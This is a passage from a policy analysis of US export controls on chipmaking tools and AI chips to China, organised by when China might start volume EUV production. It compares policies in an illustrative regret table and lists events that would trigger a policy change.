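If volume production begins in 2031, controls have only about four years to work before China has an alternative. The case for pressing hard is that these could be the most important years. Demis Hassabis expects AGI in that time, and China is so short of chips now that each one it cannot buy sets it back more than it would later. Controls on parts would also retain some value after 2031 by slowing the growth of China's fleet of EUV machines.

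The short life of the controls can also be a reason to trade them away. Beijing would value relief from a DUV ban in 2027, but much less once Chinese fabs have better machines of their own. Washington could exchange that relief for an AI agreement that outlasts the ban. The trade would also end a quarrel with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

But Beijing knows more about its EUV programme than Washington does. If it expects to succeed by 2031, it has little reason to concede much for relief from controls it will soon outgrow. If it offers large concessions, it probably expects to need foreign tools for longer, which is when Washington should be least willing to relax the controls.

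### If the date falls in the middle

If China did not start until 2034, the controls would have seven years to work, long enough for the United States to add a great deal of capacity. The United States would need to renew a tight policy during that time, because the House version of the MATCH Act would lapse just as Chinese engineers might be installing their first EUV machines in a fab. Letting the controls on parts expire then would help China when it most needed reliable suppliers.

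The best relaxed policy here would control fewer tools. Over seven years, Chinese companies will probably learn to make many of the tools that Washington now restricts, particularly for etching. Controlling those tools would then cost American and Japanese companies sales without denying China much. Washington could drop those controls one by one as Chinese substitutes appear, and keep the controls on lithography, optics and metrology. Allied governments are also more likely to enforce a short list they agree with than a long one that Washington imposes.

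Some people defend a long list of controlled tools because it is hard to tell in advance which ones China will manage to replace. Officials could find out which it has replaced by looking at what Chinese fabs buy. If fabs still choose a foreign tool when a domestic one is available, the control on that tool probably still matters.

### If the date is late, or never comes

If China builds its own EUV machines late, the EUV ban stays effective for longer, and China's computing power depends on the chips it can make with immersion DUV, smuggle, buy legally or rent. Closing these sources would have a larger and longer-lasting effect than it would with an early or middle date. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) argues that the controls have slowed China, but that older equipment is now letting it narrow the gap in AI hardware. A government that expected Chinese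 EUV machines in 2039 and tracked only EUV news could miss most of China's gains.

John Moolenaar of the House China committee wrote to Rubio in April that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as this autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

Smuggling is harder to stop with a legal ban alone. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that no single company could stop it. Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its processors. This software should be most valuable if China builds its own EUV machines late, because smuggled chips would then remain a larger part of China's supply.

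The United States could also sell China some older chips in this scenario. China would have about 5 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2035, or 2 percent if US growth was fast, so the sales would not threaten the US lead. They might also win cooperation on AI safety or ease tensions in general. This is the most convincing case for selling chips in any of the scenarios, but it applies to the 2030s. China's share is larger today, and nobody knows whether the date will be late.

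### A choice made before the date is known

One way to choose is to compare regrets. The regret of a policy in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. The numbers below are invented, and show how the calculation works:

- One point is the net benefit to the United States of denying China chipmaking tools for a year, after subtracting costs such as lost sales and quarrels with allies.
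- Denying AI chips is worth another half a point a year.
- Both benefits end when Chinese volume production begins, which is four years from 2027 in the early scenario, seven in the middle one and 12 in the late one.
- An AI agreement that Beijing keeps is worth 20 points. Relaxing both sets of controls gives a 40 percent chance of one, worth 8 points on average. Relaxing only the chip controls gives a 15 percent chance, worth 3.

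Denying both chips and tools is then worth 6 points in the early scenario, 10.5 in the middle one and 18 in the late one. Denying tools but bargaining with chips is worth 7, 10 and 15 points. Bargaining with both is worth 8 points in every scenario. The table shows the regrets.

| Policy | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips and tools | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny tools, bargain with chips | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
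| Bargain with both | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |

Bargaining with both is best in the early scenario, but it does better on average than denying both only if the probability of that scenario is above about 78 percent. The estimates in this report put that probability at 5 to 15 percent. Compared with denying both, bargaining with both gains 2 points in the early scenario, but loses 2.5 in the middle one and 10 in the late one. If the middle and late scenarios keep their ratio of 35 to 50, the average loss when the date is not early is 6.9 points ((35 × 2.5 + 50 × 10) ÷ 85). The break-even probability is therefore 6.9 ÷ (6.9 + 2).

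The result is more sensitive to the chance of a lasting agreement. With probabilities of 15, 35 and 50 percent for the three scenarios, denying both is worth 13.6 points on average. Bargaining with both would be worth the same if the chance that Beijing made and kept an agreement were 68 percent instead of 40. Someone who thinks such an agreement is that likely can reasonably prefer to bargain, whatever they think about EUV.

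Very capable AI could also change the result. If it arrived around 2031 and settled the competition, later years would not count, and all three scenarios would look like the early one. Bargaining with both would then score highest, by 2 points. But the four remaining years would matter more than usual, and if each counted for a third more, denying both would score the same as bargaining with both. An agreement already in force would also be worth more, so the choice would depend on whether one could be reached in time.

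The model also doesn't account for some choices being easier to reverse than others. Washington can deny chips now and sell them in 2029, but it cannot recover chips sold in 2027. That favours starting with denial, even for someone who thinks the middle row of the table is about right.

A few policies make sense whichever date proves right. Protecting ASML, ZEISS and their suppliers costs little, as does controlling the parts a Chinese toolmaker would need in large numbers. Expanding allied supplies of chips, memory and electricity would help if China started early, and little of it would be wasted if China never succeeded. Talks on AI safety are also worth pursuing, as long as Washington doesn't give China chips or tools in exchange before Beijing has agreed to something Washington can verify. The case for funding X-ray lithography is weaker because the work may produce nothing.

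### What should trigger a change

Officials should decide in advance which events would trigger a policy change, because otherwise people will argue about what each event means. The first two triggers below use the deadline for installing a Chinese EUV machine in a fab. The third uses the speed given in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about EUV.

| Event | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| A Chinese EUV machine exposes production wafers in a fab by the end of 2029 | Plan for an early date: tighten controls on parts and speed up allied capacity and High-NA EUV |
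| No sign of such a machine by the end of 2029 | Stop planning for an early date, prepare to renew controls that lapse in 2031, and focus on DUV output and chip imports |
| A Chinese EUV machine exposes 90 wafers an hour for months in a working fab | Shift from delaying the first chips to slowing the growth of the fleet, and try to agree on a way to count chips |
| CXMT makes enough memory for all of Huawei's processors | Give priority to limiting processor output, since memory is no longer the main constraint |
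| Huawei has AI chips it cannot sell in China | Reconsider sales of older American chips, which could now take business from Huawei |
| Beijing accepts inspections of large data centres | Raise the estimated chance of a lasting agreement and offer limited relief in stages |
| AI systems begin to do most of the work of AI researchers | Decide on chip sales and an AI agreement at once, without waiting for better evidence about EUV |

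The list does not include a Chinese announcement of an EUV breakthrough or a first batch of working chips. In the earlier worked example, even confirmed chips in 2028 left the probability of the early scenario far below the 78 percent at which trading away the controls breaks even.
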